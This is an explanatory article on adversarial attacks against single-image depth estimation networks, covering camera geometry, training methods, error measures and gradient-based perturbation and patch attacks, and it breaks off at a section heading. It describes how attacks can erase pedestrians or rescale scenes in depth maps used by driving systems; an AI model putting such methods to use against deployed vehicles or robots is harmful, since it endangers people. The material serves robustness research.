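# How small pixel perturbations and local patches degrade single-image depth estimation

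## What does a single-image depth network do, and what is an attack on it?

Single-image depth estimation is the computer vision task of predicting, from one ordinary photograph, how far the surface at each pixel is from the camera. A neural network that does this is called a depth estimator, and its output, one distance per pixel, is called a depth map. The usual term in research papers is "monocular" rather than "single-image". Engineers like the technique because most machines already have a camera, and a camera costs far less than a laser scanner.

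An adversarial attack on a depth estimator is a change to its input, computed to make the depth map wrong. In *Monocular Depth Estimators*, Mathew, Patra and Mathew (2020) reported drastic errors from pixel changes invisible to the naked eye, and also from a computed pattern covering about one per cent of the image. Such errors are possible partly because a single photograph contains so little information about distance.

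### Why one image does not fix distance

In the simplest model of a camera, the pinhole model, an object of height H at distance Z produces an image of height

h = f · H / Z

where f is the focal length, measured here in pixels. Take f = 720. An object 1.5 m tall at 20 m, roughly a car, comes out 720 × 1.5 / 20 = 54 pixels high. An object 3 m tall at 40 m also comes out 54 pixels high. Only the ratio H / Z reaches the image, so multiplying every size and every distance in a scene by the same factor leaves the picture as it was, which is why a good model village photographs like a real one.

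Focal length adds a second ambiguity, since doubling both f and Z also leaves h unchanged. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by rendering one room with several virtual cameras. Two cameras with different fields of view and positions produce similar images, even though the surfaces they show are at different distances.

Two cameras a known distance apart can avoid this problem by triangulating. In IEEE Spectrum's 2021 article *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Leaf Jiang of the start-up NODAR illustrated the problem with an adult at 50 metres and a child at 25. NODAR sells triangulating cameras, so Jiang has a stake in the comparison, but his geometry is correct.

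A single-image network relies instead on what it learned in training. The formula can be rearranged as Z = f · H / h, so anyone who recognises a car and knows roughly how tall cars are can estimate Z. The network doesn't explicitly do this calculation. It uses statistical regularities that link appearance to distance, and these work well as long as new images resemble the training images. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* lists colour, vertical position and shadows as likely examples, and argues that depending on such features makes the networks easy to attack, which is plausible but not yet demonstrated.

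Many estimators do not try to recover absolute scale because it is so hard to do. Metric depth is given in metres. Relative depth leaves the scale unknown, and often an offset too. When both are unknown, if D is a correct depth map, so is αD + β for any positive α and any β. If only the scale is unknown, the map can still show that the lorry is twice as far away as the car. If the offset is also unknown, the map still shows which is farther, but not by what ratio. Some relative estimators also work in disparity, which is proportional to one divided by the distance, so larger values mean nearer points.

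### How the networks work and how they learn

Nearly all depth estimators pair an encoder with a decoder. *ZipDepth* (Tosi, Bartolomei and colleagues, 2026) presents an easy-to-follow example, a small network designed for phones and embedded computers. The network's encoder passes the image through a series of stages, each of which coarsens the grid while storing more about each cell, until the grid has one thirty-second of the original width and height. A 640 by 480 pixel photograph becomes a grid of 20 by 15 cells. The decoder then works back up to full resolution, merging in the encoder's finer grids through skip connections because the coarse grid alone no longer holds the exact position of object edges.

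Supervised training shows the network photographs together with measured depth, usually from LiDAR (a laser scanner) or a depth camera, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. The choice of difference matters. Eigen and colleagues, whose 2014 network began the modern line of work, wrote d for the logarithm of the predicted depth minus the logarithm of the measured depth at each pixel, and used the loss

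L = mean(d²) − λ · (mean d)²

Suppose λ = 1 and every prediction is too large by the same factor s. Then d equals ln s everywhere, the two terms cancel, and the wrong scale adds nothing to the loss. Training for MiDaS, a later and influential estimator, went further by fitting the best scale and offset for each image before computing the error. This let its developers train on laser measurements, stereo films and photo reconstructions together, although the units did not match.

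Self-supervised training avoids the need for measured depth, which is expensive to collect. The network predicts depth from the left image of a stereo pair, and a program uses that depth to calculate where each pixel should appear in the right image. A mismatch in pixel colours between the image rebuilt this way and the real one indicates that the depth was wrong, and serves as the training signal. Training can also use video, with neighbouring frames replacing the second camera's image and a second network estimating how the camera moved between frames. A video-trained network generally learns only relative depth, because a scene twice as large, crossed at twice the speed, produces the same frames.

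A good part of the evidence on attacks concerns self-supervised estimators that no longer lead the accuracy tables. Mathew and colleagues considered the best estimators of 2020 to be self-supervised and attacked six of them, including Monodepth2. In *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues attacked Monodepth2 and two other self-supervised networks.

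### From convolutional networks to foundation models

The early estimators were convolutional networks, in which each unit computes from a small neighbourhood of the layer below. This suits fine detail but makes it hard to keep distant parts of a scene consistent. Vision transformers cut the image into tiles and let every tile exchange information with every other. Liu and colleagues credit the transformer-based DPT with up to 28 per cent lower relative error than convolutional baselines, and its layout, a transformer encoder with a convolutional decoder, became the common one. Diffusion-based estimators are built from image generators. Marigold, the best-known, adapts Stable Diffusion to turn random noise step by step into a depth map that fits the photograph. Its depth maps are detailed, but it needed about 24 seconds for one image of 578 by 578 pixels, and several successors cut the process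 to a single step.

"Foundation depth model" describes scale and purpose, and the term covers both transformers and diffusion models. Such an estimator builds on a large pretrained network and should work on any scene without further training. The first Depth Anything used 1.5 million labelled images and 62 million unlabelled ones, for which other depth models supplied the labels. These are the main estimators in Liu and colleagues' 2026 comparison:

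| Estimator | Output | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | relative | transformer; a teacher network learns from synthetic scenes |
| Depth Anything V3 | relative | plain transformer that predicts depth together with viewing rays |
| MoGe-2 | metric | predicts shape first, then one overall scale |
| Metric3D v2 | metric | converts images to a standard camera; needs the real camera's parameters |
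| UniDepthV2 | metric | infers the camera's parameters from the image |
| Depth Pro | metric | infers the focal length from the image |
| FoundationGeo | metric | corrects scale and ray direction pixel by pixel |
| Marigold | relative | adapted image generator |

These networks are accurate on undisturbed images. After Liu and colleagues fit scale and offset, MoGe-2's average relative error is 3.4 per cent on their indoor test images and 4.8 per cent on driving scenes.

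Large depth models may be too slow to run on board a vehicle or robot. Tosi and colleagues put the large version of Depth Anything V2 at about 335 million parameters and measured its speed at 0.3 frames per second on a 15-watt Jetson Orin NX, a common embedded computer. Their own network has 6.1 million parameters and reached 34 frames per second on the same board. A machine with limited power may well use a small network, and results from large networks may not hold for it.

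Three datasets recur in the experiments. KITTI contains 1242-by-375-pixel images of driving scenes, with LiDAR depth for only about 5 per cent of the pixels. Cityscapes contains stereo images of street scenes in 50 cities, most of them German, and its reference depth comes from matching the two views. NYUv2 covers 464 indoor scenes filmed with a Kinect depth camera, whose measurements are dense but short in range.

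### Where machines use single-image depth

Driving researchers often convert the depth map into a cloud of 3D points, known as pseudo-LiDAR, and run a vehicle detector on it. Small drones use depth maps to avoid obstacles, and Liu and colleagues cite one system that estimates depth on board at 30 frames per second. Robot arms can use depth maps for grasping, although industrial systems typically keep dedicated depth sensors because they are more reliable. Single-image depth is useful in surgery because an endoscope often provides only one view and leaves no room for a laser scanner. Several groups have adapted Depth Anything to endoscopic images. Most of these examples are research systems.

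Less is publicly known about depth estimation in commercial vehicles than attack papers tend to suggest. Tesla's own undated recruitment page, *AI & Robotics*, lists "monocular depth estimation" among the tasks of the networks that process each camera's images. The page also describes other networks that combine video from all the cameras into a view from above, but it does not explain how the depth estimates feed into driving decisions. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, had said the company used pseudo-LiDAR. Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University, an outside expert, judged that Tesla "probably" learned depth from images instead of triangulating. More recently, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president of AI, has described the company's Full Self-Driving software as an end-to-end neural network that uses only cameras, which makes it harder still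 to tell from outside whether a separate depth map affects steering or braking.

Papers on attacks make stronger claims about how single-image depth is used. Cheng and colleagues call it a critical component of vision-based driving systems and name Tesla and Toyota as examples in their abstract, but their introduction says only that Toyota and Huawei are "actively investigating" the technique. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes it as "extensively applied in autonomous driving". Mathew and colleagues mention self-driving cars and surgical devices. Tesla's page supports the claim that a manufacturer has built such networks, but not the further assumption that one wrong depth map would make a car drive incorrectly.

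### What counts as an attack

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and most of its vocabulary applies to depth estimation with small changes. NIST words its definitions largely for classifiers, where an attack succeeds when the predicted label changes. A depth map has no such label, so an attack on it succeeds by degrees, and how large the damage looks depends on the error measure.

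A perturbation is a small change spread over the pixels of the whole image. Given an image I and a network f, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that pushes f(I + δ) as far as possible from the right answer without changing any pixel value by more than ε. This limit is called the budget, and some papers write it as η or ξ. The attacker can use measured depth as the right answer, or the clean prediction f(I), which is the network's depth map for the unaltered image. Mathew and colleagues used the clean prediction because measured depth is scarce, so their attacks needed no laser scanner.

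Budgets usually refer to pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas an ordinary image file stores each colour in 256 levels, from 0 to 255. Multiplying a budget by 255 converts it to levels, so 0.02 allows a change of about 5 levels. Mathew and colleagues tested 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, or roughly 3, 13 and 25 levels. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) gives its budget in levels, using 8/255, or about 0.03, against a depth estimator on NYUv2. Papers tend to call all such changes imperceptible, which is plausible at 3 levels, but at 25, a tenth of the range from black to white, a viewer might well notice a texture on a clear sky or a plain wall.

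A patch attack instead replaces a small region of the image with a computed pattern whose pixels may take any value. The patch is visible, but someone could print it and put it in front of the camera, whereas perturbing the whole image requires access to the pixels after the camera has recorded them. Mathew and colleagues used square patches 50 to 100 pixels wide, about 0.5 to 2 per cent of a KITTI image. Cheng and colleagues report a patch covering a ninth of the rear of a vehicle, which is hard to compare directly because its share of the image depends on how close the vehicle is.

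Most attacks are designed to cause a large error of any kind. A targeted attack is designed to produce a particular wrong depth map, such as one with a pedestrian missing, so it minimises the distance between f(I + δ) and that map. Attacks also differ in how many images they must work on. To compute a perturbation for one photograph, the attacker needs that exact photograph in advance, which is hardly possible with a moving camera. A universal perturbation (Mathew and colleagues call it "global") is one fixed pattern that causes errors on many images, including ones the attacker has never seen.

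Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute directly how each pixel influences the output. NIST's broader definition also includes knowledge of the training data, and it covers adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about any defence and designs the attack to get around it. NIST assumes this much knowledge because white-box tests show how a system holds up in the worst case. A black-box attacker has none of this knowledge and can at most submit images and look at the results. Such an attacker can still try transfer, which means computing the altered image on a different network that they do have and hoping it also misleads the target. Gray-box access, in NIST's terms, falls between the two, for example when the attacker knows a network's architecture but not its weights. An attacker who guesses that a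 product contains a fine-tuned copy of a public depth model would be in roughly that position.

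## How is the damage to a depth map measured?

A depth map for one KITTI image holds 465,750 distances. To measure the damage from an attack, researchers compare two such maps pixel by pixel and reduce the differences to one number. They do this in several ways, and the same attack can look harmless by one measure and severe by another.

### What the common measures weight

Let p be the depth under test at a pixel and r the reference depth there. Most papers report some of the following, taken over the pixels that have a reference depth:

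AbsRel = mean of |p − r| / r

RMSE = √(mean of (p − r)²)

δ1 = share of pixels where the larger of p/r and r/p is below 1.25

Lower AbsRel and RMSE and higher δ1 indicate a more accurate depth map. These definitions are still in use. *OpenDepth* (2026), which presents a new estimator, reports AbsRel and δ1 in this form, and *SpatialBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of 3D space, reports AbsRel and RMSE in the same form.

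AbsRel divides each error by the true distance, so an error of 1 m counts as 0.2 at 5 m and 0.02 at 50 m. That suits driving and robotics, where near obstacles matter most. But because depth cannot fall below zero, a prediction that is too near adds at most 1 at any pixel, while one that is too far can add any amount. An attack that makes an object at 10 m appear at 40 m gives an AbsRel of 3 on the object's pixels. Making an object at 40 m appear at 10 m gives 0.75, although the depth is wrong by a factor of four in both cases.

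Root mean square error (RMSE) squares the errors, so one pixel that is wrong by 30 m weighs as much as 900 pixels that are wrong by 1 m. Outdoors, the largest errors in metres tend to be far from the camera, so RMSE can mostly reflect errors in the background. δ1 is the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. It ignores the size of the error on either side of that limit, so a prediction 24 per cent too far counts as correct, and one 26 per cent too far counts as just as wrong as one at four times the true depth. *SpatialBench* uses stricter limits of 1.03, 1.05 and 1.10, which make small shifts easier to detect.

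Papers on attacks often add a percentage:

relative degradation = 100 × (E_attacked − E_clean) / E_clean

Here E is the error, usually RMSE or AbsRel, on the attacked and the clean images. The relative degradation can differ greatly between the two metrics, so any quoted figure has to name the one used. When Mathew and colleagues put a 72-by-72-pixel patch into KITTI images, the RMSE of DDVO, one of their self-supervised networks, rose from 5.51 to 6.95 m, or 26 per cent, while its AbsRel rose from 0.149 to 0.158, or 6 per cent. The larger rise in RMSE would be consistent with errors lying mostly on distant pixels. In the same paper, a universal perturbation with a budget of 0.05 affected Monodepth2's AbsRel more, raising it by 152 per cent while RMSE doubled.

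The percentage also depends on the network's clean error. If an attack adds 0.05 to AbsRel, the error rises by 28 per cent for the weakest of the six networks, which has a clean AbsRel of 0.176, but by 45 per cent for the original Monodepth, which has a clean AbsRel of 0.110. The more accurate network therefore looks more fragile after the same added error. The raw errors before and after the attack are safer to read, and they also allow a check on the arithmetic. For a 100-by-100 patch on DDVO, the paper prints a degradation of 45 per cent, but its RMSE values of 5.51 and 7.60 m give 38 per cent.

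### Error against what?

The reference r can be measured depth, the clean prediction, or the false depth map that a targeted attack aims for, and these are not interchangeable.

Comparing the attacked map with measured depth shows how wrong it is about the real scene. Mathew and colleagues scored their attacks this way, although they computed the attacks from clean predictions. The drawback is that measured depth is sparse. If LiDAR reaches 5 per cent of the 5,184 pixels in a 72-by-72 patch, only about 260 have a reference. The error also combines the attack's effect with mistakes the network was already making, and the two can partly cancel. *BiTAA* (Zhang, Zhou and Yin, 2025) presents a single altered 3D object designed to mislead both object detectors and depth estimators. In its comparison with older attacks, one aimed at detectors changed the depth map but moved it slightly closer to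 the reference on average, lowering the RMSE from 1.2906 to 1.2648.

Comparing the attacked depth map with the clean prediction isolates what the attack changed. The clean prediction also covers every pixel, so work on patches often uses it as the reference. But this comparison can't show whether the attack made the depth map less accurate. If a network predicts 15 m for a car that is really 10 m away, an attack that shifts the prediction to 10 m counts as 5 m of damage, even though it corrects the error. Relative degradation is also undefined with this reference, because the formula divides by the clean map's difference from the reference, which is zero.

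A score against the clean prediction also needs a control. Zheng and colleagues covered simulated vehicles with computed textures and reported a mean depth change of 12.75 on Monodepth2. An ordinary car in the same test scored 1.25, so the comparison evidently involved some variation besides the attack. A car in random colours scored 3.07. The computed textures therefore changed depth about four times as much as random colours did, which is still a large effect.

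In *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020) computed the absolute relative error between the attacked prediction and the depth map they wanted the network to produce, so a low value, rather than a high one, means that the attack succeeded. One of their targets placed the whole scene 10 per cent farther away. The prediction for an unaltered image already has an error of 0.1 / 1.1, or about 0.09, against that target. The attack reduced the error to roughly 0.03 with a perturbation budget of 0.002, and to less than 0.005 with a budget of 0.02. A reader who mistook that last figure for an error against the clean prediction would conclude that the attack had done almost nothing, when it had shifted nearly everything by the intended 10 per cent.

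### A pedestrian disappears and AbsRel is 0.03

Take the clean prediction as reference, and suppose a patch moves 1 per cent of the pixels from 10 m to 40 m while the rest stay put. Then

AbsRel = 0.01 × 30 / 10 = 0.03

RMSE = √(0.01 × 30²) = 3 m

and δ1 falls from 100 to 99 per cent.

With the focal length of 720 pixels from the pinhole example, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and half a metre wide, standing 10 m away, fills about 122 by 36 pixels, or just under 1 per cent of a KITTI image. A person can therefore in effect vanish into the background of the depth map and produce only these modest numbers. An AbsRel of 0.03 is even a little below MoGe-2's error on undisturbed indoor images.

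RMSE gives the strongest hint of the three, but it would also be 3 m if every pixel were wrong by 3 m. A single average over the image cannot distinguish these two cases, which are very different for a driver.

### Rescaling can remove the damage before anyone measures it

Suppose an attack makes the whole scene appear 20 per cent too far away. AbsRel is then 0.20, but δ1 stays at 100 per cent because 1.2 is below the 1.25 threshold. If the scene appeared 26 per cent too far away, δ1 would drop to zero. With the 20 per cent error, a car at 30 m appears at 36 m, so a vehicle relying on the depth map would overestimate its braking room by 6 m.

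Many evaluations would report no error for a map in which an attack has multiplied every depth by 1.2. For relative depth, evaluators rescale each prediction to fit the reference before computing the measures. Dividing this map by 1.2 restores the clean prediction exactly, so AbsRel and RMSE measured against that prediction fall to zero. Rescaling is reasonable on clean images when a network predicts only relative depth, but it also hides a successful attack on scale. Wong and colleagues avoided the problem by attacking the version of Monodepth2 trained on stereo pairs, whose output is in metres.

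The fitting itself varies. *SpatialBench* computes the ratio of reference to predicted depth at every valid pixel and multiplies the frame by the median ratio. *OpenDepth* fits both a scale a and an offset b in disparity, by choosing the pair that minimises

sum of (a · q + b − 1/r)²

where q is the network's raw output, and then turns the result back into depth. The difference matters when a patch has produced a few extreme values. Take a flat wall at 10 m, with 1 per cent of its pixels moved to 40 m as before, and fit only a scale:

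| Fit of the scale | Factor applied to depth | AbsRel afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none, or median ratio | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| least squares in depth | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| least squares in disparity | 1.00 | 0.03 |

A least-squares fit in depth shrinks the depth of the entire wall to accommodate the outliers, so the 99 per cent of pixels that the patch never changed have errors of about 1 m. A fit in disparity is hardly affected, because 40 m corresponds to a small disparity. A patch that made part of the wall look much too near would affect the disparity fit strongly.

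Wu, Nugent and colleagues (2025), in *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation*, generated 95 synthetic scenes, distorted the correct depth maps in controlled ways to produce 5,320 distorted maps, and recorded how strongly nine common measures responded. After scale and offset were fitted in disparity, AbsRel did not respond to changes of scale and offset in disparity, as follows from the algebra. People who saw a photograph with such a distorted map tended to notice the distortion. Wu and colleagues also point out that two measures with the same name differ if the fitting differs, and that two papers can each report five to seven measures with none in common.

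The paper's other main finding is that all the established measures responded very weakly, compared with human judges, when a smooth surface became bumpy. An attack that rippled a flat road by a few centimetres would barely change AbsRel, however much it affected a robot driving there. The paper proposes a measure that compares the angles between nearby surfaces in the two maps. It doesn't claim that human judgement is the right standard for every use, and for braking distance it probably isn't.

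The choice of pixels used in the fit can matter as much as the formula. Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, tested estimators on generated scenes and usually scored a single object, such as a chair, after fitting scale or scale and offset on that object's pixels alone. This suits their aim of testing whether an estimator recovers the object's shape when the lighting or the camera changes, but it would be a poor way to score an attack. If all of the pedestrian's pixels moved from 10 m to 40 m, a fit on those pixels would divide their depths by four and leave no error.

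An evaluator can keep a scale attack on a relative estimator visible by fitting scale and offset once, on the clean prediction, and applying the same values to the attacked map. This assumes that the network's arbitrary scale would otherwise stay the same between two nearly identical images, which the evaluator could check with random noise of the same size as the perturbation.

The permitted range of depths also affects the result. After fitting, Nugent and colleagues clip depths to between 10 cm and 1,000 m. If an attack pushes the predicted depth of an object at 40 m towards infinity, each of the object's pixels adds 24 to the sum used to compute AbsRel. With an upper limit of 80 m, each would add 1.

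### Measures for a patch and its target

*Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* describes a patch designed to cause errors only around itself. An average over the whole image dilutes such errors, so papers on patches usually restrict the count to a region, called a mask. Cheng and colleagues defined two measures that later work took over, at least in name:

E_d = mean of |attacked depth − clean depth| over the target object

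R_a = share of the object's pixels where that difference is at least 10 m

For the vanished pedestrian, E_d is 30 m and R_a is 100 per cent, which reflect the disappearance much better than an AbsRel of 0.03. The two measures also complement each other. In the test by Zheng and colleagues, the mean change E_d was 12.75 and R_a was 0.496, so about half of the vehicle's pixels moved by less than 10 and the rest moved by more than 15 on average.

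The definitions of E_d and R_a have changed from one paper to the next. *APARATE* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), which presents a patch attack on cars and pedestrians, replaces metres with disparity, rescaled so that the farthest point in the image is 0 and the nearest is 1. *SAAM* (2023), by some of the same researchers, describes R_a as a proportion of the scene, but its formula divides by the number of pixels in a mask M_P. In *APARATE*, M_P stands for the patch. If it means the same in *SAAM*, the ratio can exceed 1 whenever the damage spreads beyond the patch.

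| Work | Region | A pixel counts as affected if its value changes by |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | target object | 10 m or more |
| Zheng and colleagues | whole vehicle | 10 or more |
| Guesmi and colleagues, near pixels | box around the object | more than 0.1 of the disparity range |
| Guesmi and colleagues, far pixels | box around the object | more than 0.01 of the disparity range |
| *SAAM* | mask M_P | more than 0.1 |

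These thresholds can give opposite results for the same attack. Suppose the nearest point in a street scene is at 5 m and the farthest at 100 m. On the rescaled disparity axis, a car at 12 m is at 0.39 and a car at 20 m is at 0.21. An attack that moves every pixel of the car from 12 m to 20 m therefore changes disparity by 0.18. Under the definition in *APARATE*, it has affected 100 per cent of the car, but under that of Cheng and colleagues it has affected none of it, because the 8 m change is below their 10 m threshold.

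The same calculation casts doubt on the figures in metres that Guesmi and colleagues give. On Monodepth2 they measured a mean disparity change of 0.55 for near objects. They read this as a 55 per cent change in distance, assumed a hypothetical camera range of 100 m, and concluded that a car at 20 m could appear to be more than 31 m away. But disparity does not change linearly with distance. In the street scene above, the disparity halfway between "near" and "far" corresponds to 9.5 m, not the 50 m they assume, and a car at 20 m has a disparity of only 0.21, which cannot fall by 0.55. The disparity results may be sound, but the "14 meters" in the paper's abstract is not comparable with the 6 m that Cheng and colleagues report for their patch.

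Two groups have each rerun earlier attacks under a single protocol, so the numbers within each table are comparable, but the two tables disagree. Guesmi and colleagues found the patch of Cheng and colleagues stronger than the one from *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, with disparity changes of 0.21 and 0.13 on near objects. Zheng and colleagues found the reverse on the same network, with 5.62 for the patch of Cheng and colleagues and 6.14 for the other. They also obtained an R_a of only 0.265 for *APARATE*, whose own paper reports 0.99 for near objects and 0.87 for far ones. This gap isn't a failed replication, because the test conditions differed. Zheng and colleagues used the threshold of 10, simulated scenes and viewpoints all around the car, and they spread each pattern over the curved bodywork, which its designers had not intended.

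All of these regional measures discard the direction of the error, although a car that seems too far away and one that seems too near pose different dangers. Zhang and colleagues keep the sign by averaging log(attacked depth) − log(clean depth) over the target region. When they aimed for a shift of +0.10, they obtained +0.1015, or depths about 11 per cent too large. Errors in opposite directions cancel in a signed average, so it should be reported with an unsigned measure. The paper also uses the misleading label "RMSE (log)" for a measure whose formula contains no logarithm.

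An attack success rate is the share of trials that meet some criterion, such as a mean depth error above 5 m or half of the object's pixels moved by 10 m. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing that criterion. The 93 per cent success rate in the abstract of Cheng and colleagues refers to a 3D object detector that works from the depth map, not to the depth map itself. A modest depth error may be enough to make the detector miss a car, even though a large error may not always do so.

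## How can a change too small to see distort a whole depth map?

A photograph contains hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and an attacker who can edit the image can change all of them. Each change may be invisible and have almost no effect on the predicted depth. But if the attacker chooses the changes so that they all push the prediction in the same direction, the effects can add up to metres of error.

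### Adding up tiny effects

Monodepth2 takes images of 640 by 192 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes n = 368,640 input values. Let p be the predicted depth at one output pixel. For a small perturbation δ, calculus gives

p(I + δ) ≈ p(I) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where gᵢ is the gradient for input value i, or the rate at which p changes when that value changes. No δᵢ may be larger than the budget ε. The sum is therefore largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as its gradient, and the depth then changes by

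ε × n × (mean size of the gradients)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the gradients have a mean size of 0.001 m per unit. Raising one colour value all the way from 0 to 1 would then move the prediction by a millimetre. With ε = 0.02, about 5 of the 256 levels, each value contributes a fiftieth of a millimetre. Together they contribute

0.02 × 368,640 × 0.001 ≈ 7.4 m

Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing, because about half of the changes push the prediction nearer and half push it farther away. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n, here 607, so the noise moves the prediction by only

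0.02 × 607 × 0.001 ≈ 0.01 m

A network can therefore be steady under ordinary camera noise and still be wrong by metres under a perturbation that is no stronger.

Real networks can be more sensitive than this example. With a perturbation budget of 0.002, Wong and colleagues shifted Monodepth2's depth map by about 7 per cent, against a target of 10 per cent. At a depth of 20 m, that is a shift of 1.4 m, about twice what the example's gradient would allow. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* applies the same first-order expansion to a network's internal features instead of its depths.

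The formula covers only one output pixel, but the attacker has a single perturbation for all 122,880 pixels in the depth map. When the output pixels all depend on one encoder, they probably share most of their gradients. If so, moving the whole scene nearer or farther should be easier than moving some parts nearer and others farther.

The gradients also change as the image changes, so gradients computed at the original image become a poor guide once pixels have changed by a few levels. Wong and colleagues could rescale a scene by up to about 15 per cent with a budget of 0.002. Making the budget two and a half times as large, at 0.005, raised that limit only to about 20 per cent.

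Within a small range, the behaviour looks fairly linear. Wong and colleagues took a perturbation that mirrors the depth map from left to right and added a quarter, a half and three quarters of it to the image. In their example, the predicted scene flipped gradually as they added more. When they added together two perturbations, one for a scene 10 per cent nearer and one for a scene 10 per cent farther, the prediction returned almost to the original. This second result is limited evidence of linearity, because the two perturbations nearly cancelled and left the image almost unchanged. But the cancellation itself fits the linear formula, which predicts that opposite goals should lead to opposite perturbations.

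### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2014, follows directly from this argument. The attacker chooses a loss L that measures how wrong the depth map is, computes its gradient with respect to every input value, and moves each value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

attacked image = I + ε · sign(∇L)

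The formula does not use the size of each gradient. The budget limits each value separately, so the attacker gains nothing by changing the less influential values by less than the limit.

FGSM has no direction to follow when the attacker uses the clean prediction as the reference. For the unaltered image, the squared difference between the prediction and the reference is zero, which is its minimum, so the gradient is also zero. The attacker can avoid this by adding a little random noise first or by using measured depth as the reference.

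The iterative version takes a small step, computes the gradient again at the new image, and repeats. After each step it clips the perturbation, moving any pixel value more than ε from the original back to that limit. Recent papers mostly call this procedure projected gradient descent (PGD) and often start it from a random point. A variant with momentum keeps a running sum of past gradients, so one unhelpful gradient has less influence on the direction of the step.

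Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, compared these three methods. (They are a different group from the makers of *BiTAA*.) Their four networks had different convolutional encoders, and they trained all four on measured depth. They attacked 6,852 KITTI images with a budget of 16 levels, or 0.063, and obtained these RMSE values in metres:

| Encoder | Clean | One step | 20 steps | 20 steps with momentum |
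|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.22 | 11.54 | 35.05 | 32.37 |
| VGG-16 | 4.42 | 11.50 | 37.40 | 36.23 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.17 | 11.58 | 42.27 | 38.37 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.70 | 12.54 | 25.25 | 24.52 |

A single step raised the error to almost three times its clean value, and twenty steps raised it to between five and ten times. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, the first step would be the best possible attack, so the other nineteen would add nothing. The linear argument therefore explains why small changes can matter, but it greatly understates how much damage they can do at this budget. Momentum made the attacks slightly weaker here, and helped mainly when the group tried the altered images on a different network.

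### Aiming at a chosen depth map

For their targeted attacks, Wong and colleagues chose a false depth map D and searched for a perturbation that would produce it, by minimising

loss = mean of |f(I + δ) − D| / D

Dividing by D normalises the loss, so a one-metre error counts more on near objects, as in AbsRel. Wong and colleagues also used this measure to evaluate the attack, which therefore directly optimises its own evaluation score.

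The search starts with no perturbation and takes 500 steps. Each step moves the perturbation against the gradient of the loss and clips every value to the range from −ε to ε. Unlike FGSM, the search uses the size of the gradient as well as its sign, so it barely changes pixels that have little influence on the result. The search took about 12 seconds per image on the group's graphics card.

Wong and colleagues compared their method with DAG, an attack that Xie and colleagues designed for semantic segmentation, which assigns each pixel a class such as "road" or "car". DAG pulls the output towards the target and pushes it away from the original. This works well in segmentation because the class probabilities at a pixel add up to one. Any probability that the push removes from "car" has to go to other classes, and the pull directs it to the target class.

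Depth has no such fixed total. Suppose that the clean prediction at a pixel is 10 m, the target is 11 m, and the attacker measures both the pull and the push as squared distances. (This is a simplification of DAG.) The quantity to minimise is then

(p − 11)² − (p − 10)² = 21 − 2p

This value keeps falling as p grows, so a prediction of 50 m scores better than the 11 m the attacker wanted. The pull alone, (p − 11)², is smallest at exactly 11 m. In Wong and colleagues' tests, DAG did overshoot and consistently ended farther from the target than their method under the same budget.

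The main experiment used 200 KITTI scenes and four targets, which were to make the whole scene appear 5 or 10 per cent nearer or farther. With a budget of 0.002, the attack came within about 1 per cent of the 5 per cent targets. With a budget of 0.02, it came within about 0.5 per cent of all four. It also reached a 30 per cent change with about 1 per cent error and a 45 per cent change with less than 2 per cent error, although results at the largest scales varied a lot between images. A 45 per cent increase makes a car at 20 m appear to be at 29 m.

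Mirroring the depth map from left to right was harder because it requires making some surfaces nearer and others farther in the same image. It succeeded with a perturbation limit of 0.02, but needed about twice as much total perturbation as rescaling the depth map by 10 per cent.

The perturbations mostly failed to turn the depth map upside down. The error stayed at about 15 per cent even with a perturbation of 0.02, and parts of the cars and the road remained at the bottom of the map. Wong and colleagues suspected that the network had learned from driving images that the lower half is near. When they tested this with upside-down photographs, the network still predicted smaller depths for the lower half, which was now sky. The vertical flip was harder than the horizontal one on these driving scenes, but it was easier indoors for VNL, a network trained on measured depth in NYUv2 rooms. The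 indoor test used only 20 images.

Wong and colleagues also used the depth map predicted from a different, unaltered KITTI photograph as the target. In their examples, cars vanish from the depth map, trees replace a road sign, and walls appear along an open street. The total perturbation was only slightly larger than for a horizontal flip. So the attack can produce structures absent from the photograph, as long as the false scene has the usual layout of a street. The same method can erase a single pedestrian.

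Zhang and colleagues changed the predicted depth of individual objects. Their target map set the object's pixels to 100 m and used the measured depth everywhere else. They chose cars, pedestrians and riders less than 50 m away, whose predicted depth averaged about 21 m. Twenty steps raised that average to between 56 and 79 m, depending on the network, while a single step of FGSM raised it to only 24 to 31 m. A single gradient step therefore works poorly when the attacker has to change one object's depth and leave the rest of the map unchanged.

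In one photograph, the attack made a car at 11.4 m appear at distances between 4.4 and 80.8 m. The paper's claim that it can move objects to an arbitrary distance is overstated, because on average none of the four networks reached the 100 m target. A pole elsewhere in the picture kept its shape in the depth map, but the averages cover only the object's own pixels, so they don't measure how well the attack preserved the surroundings in general.

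### One pattern for every image

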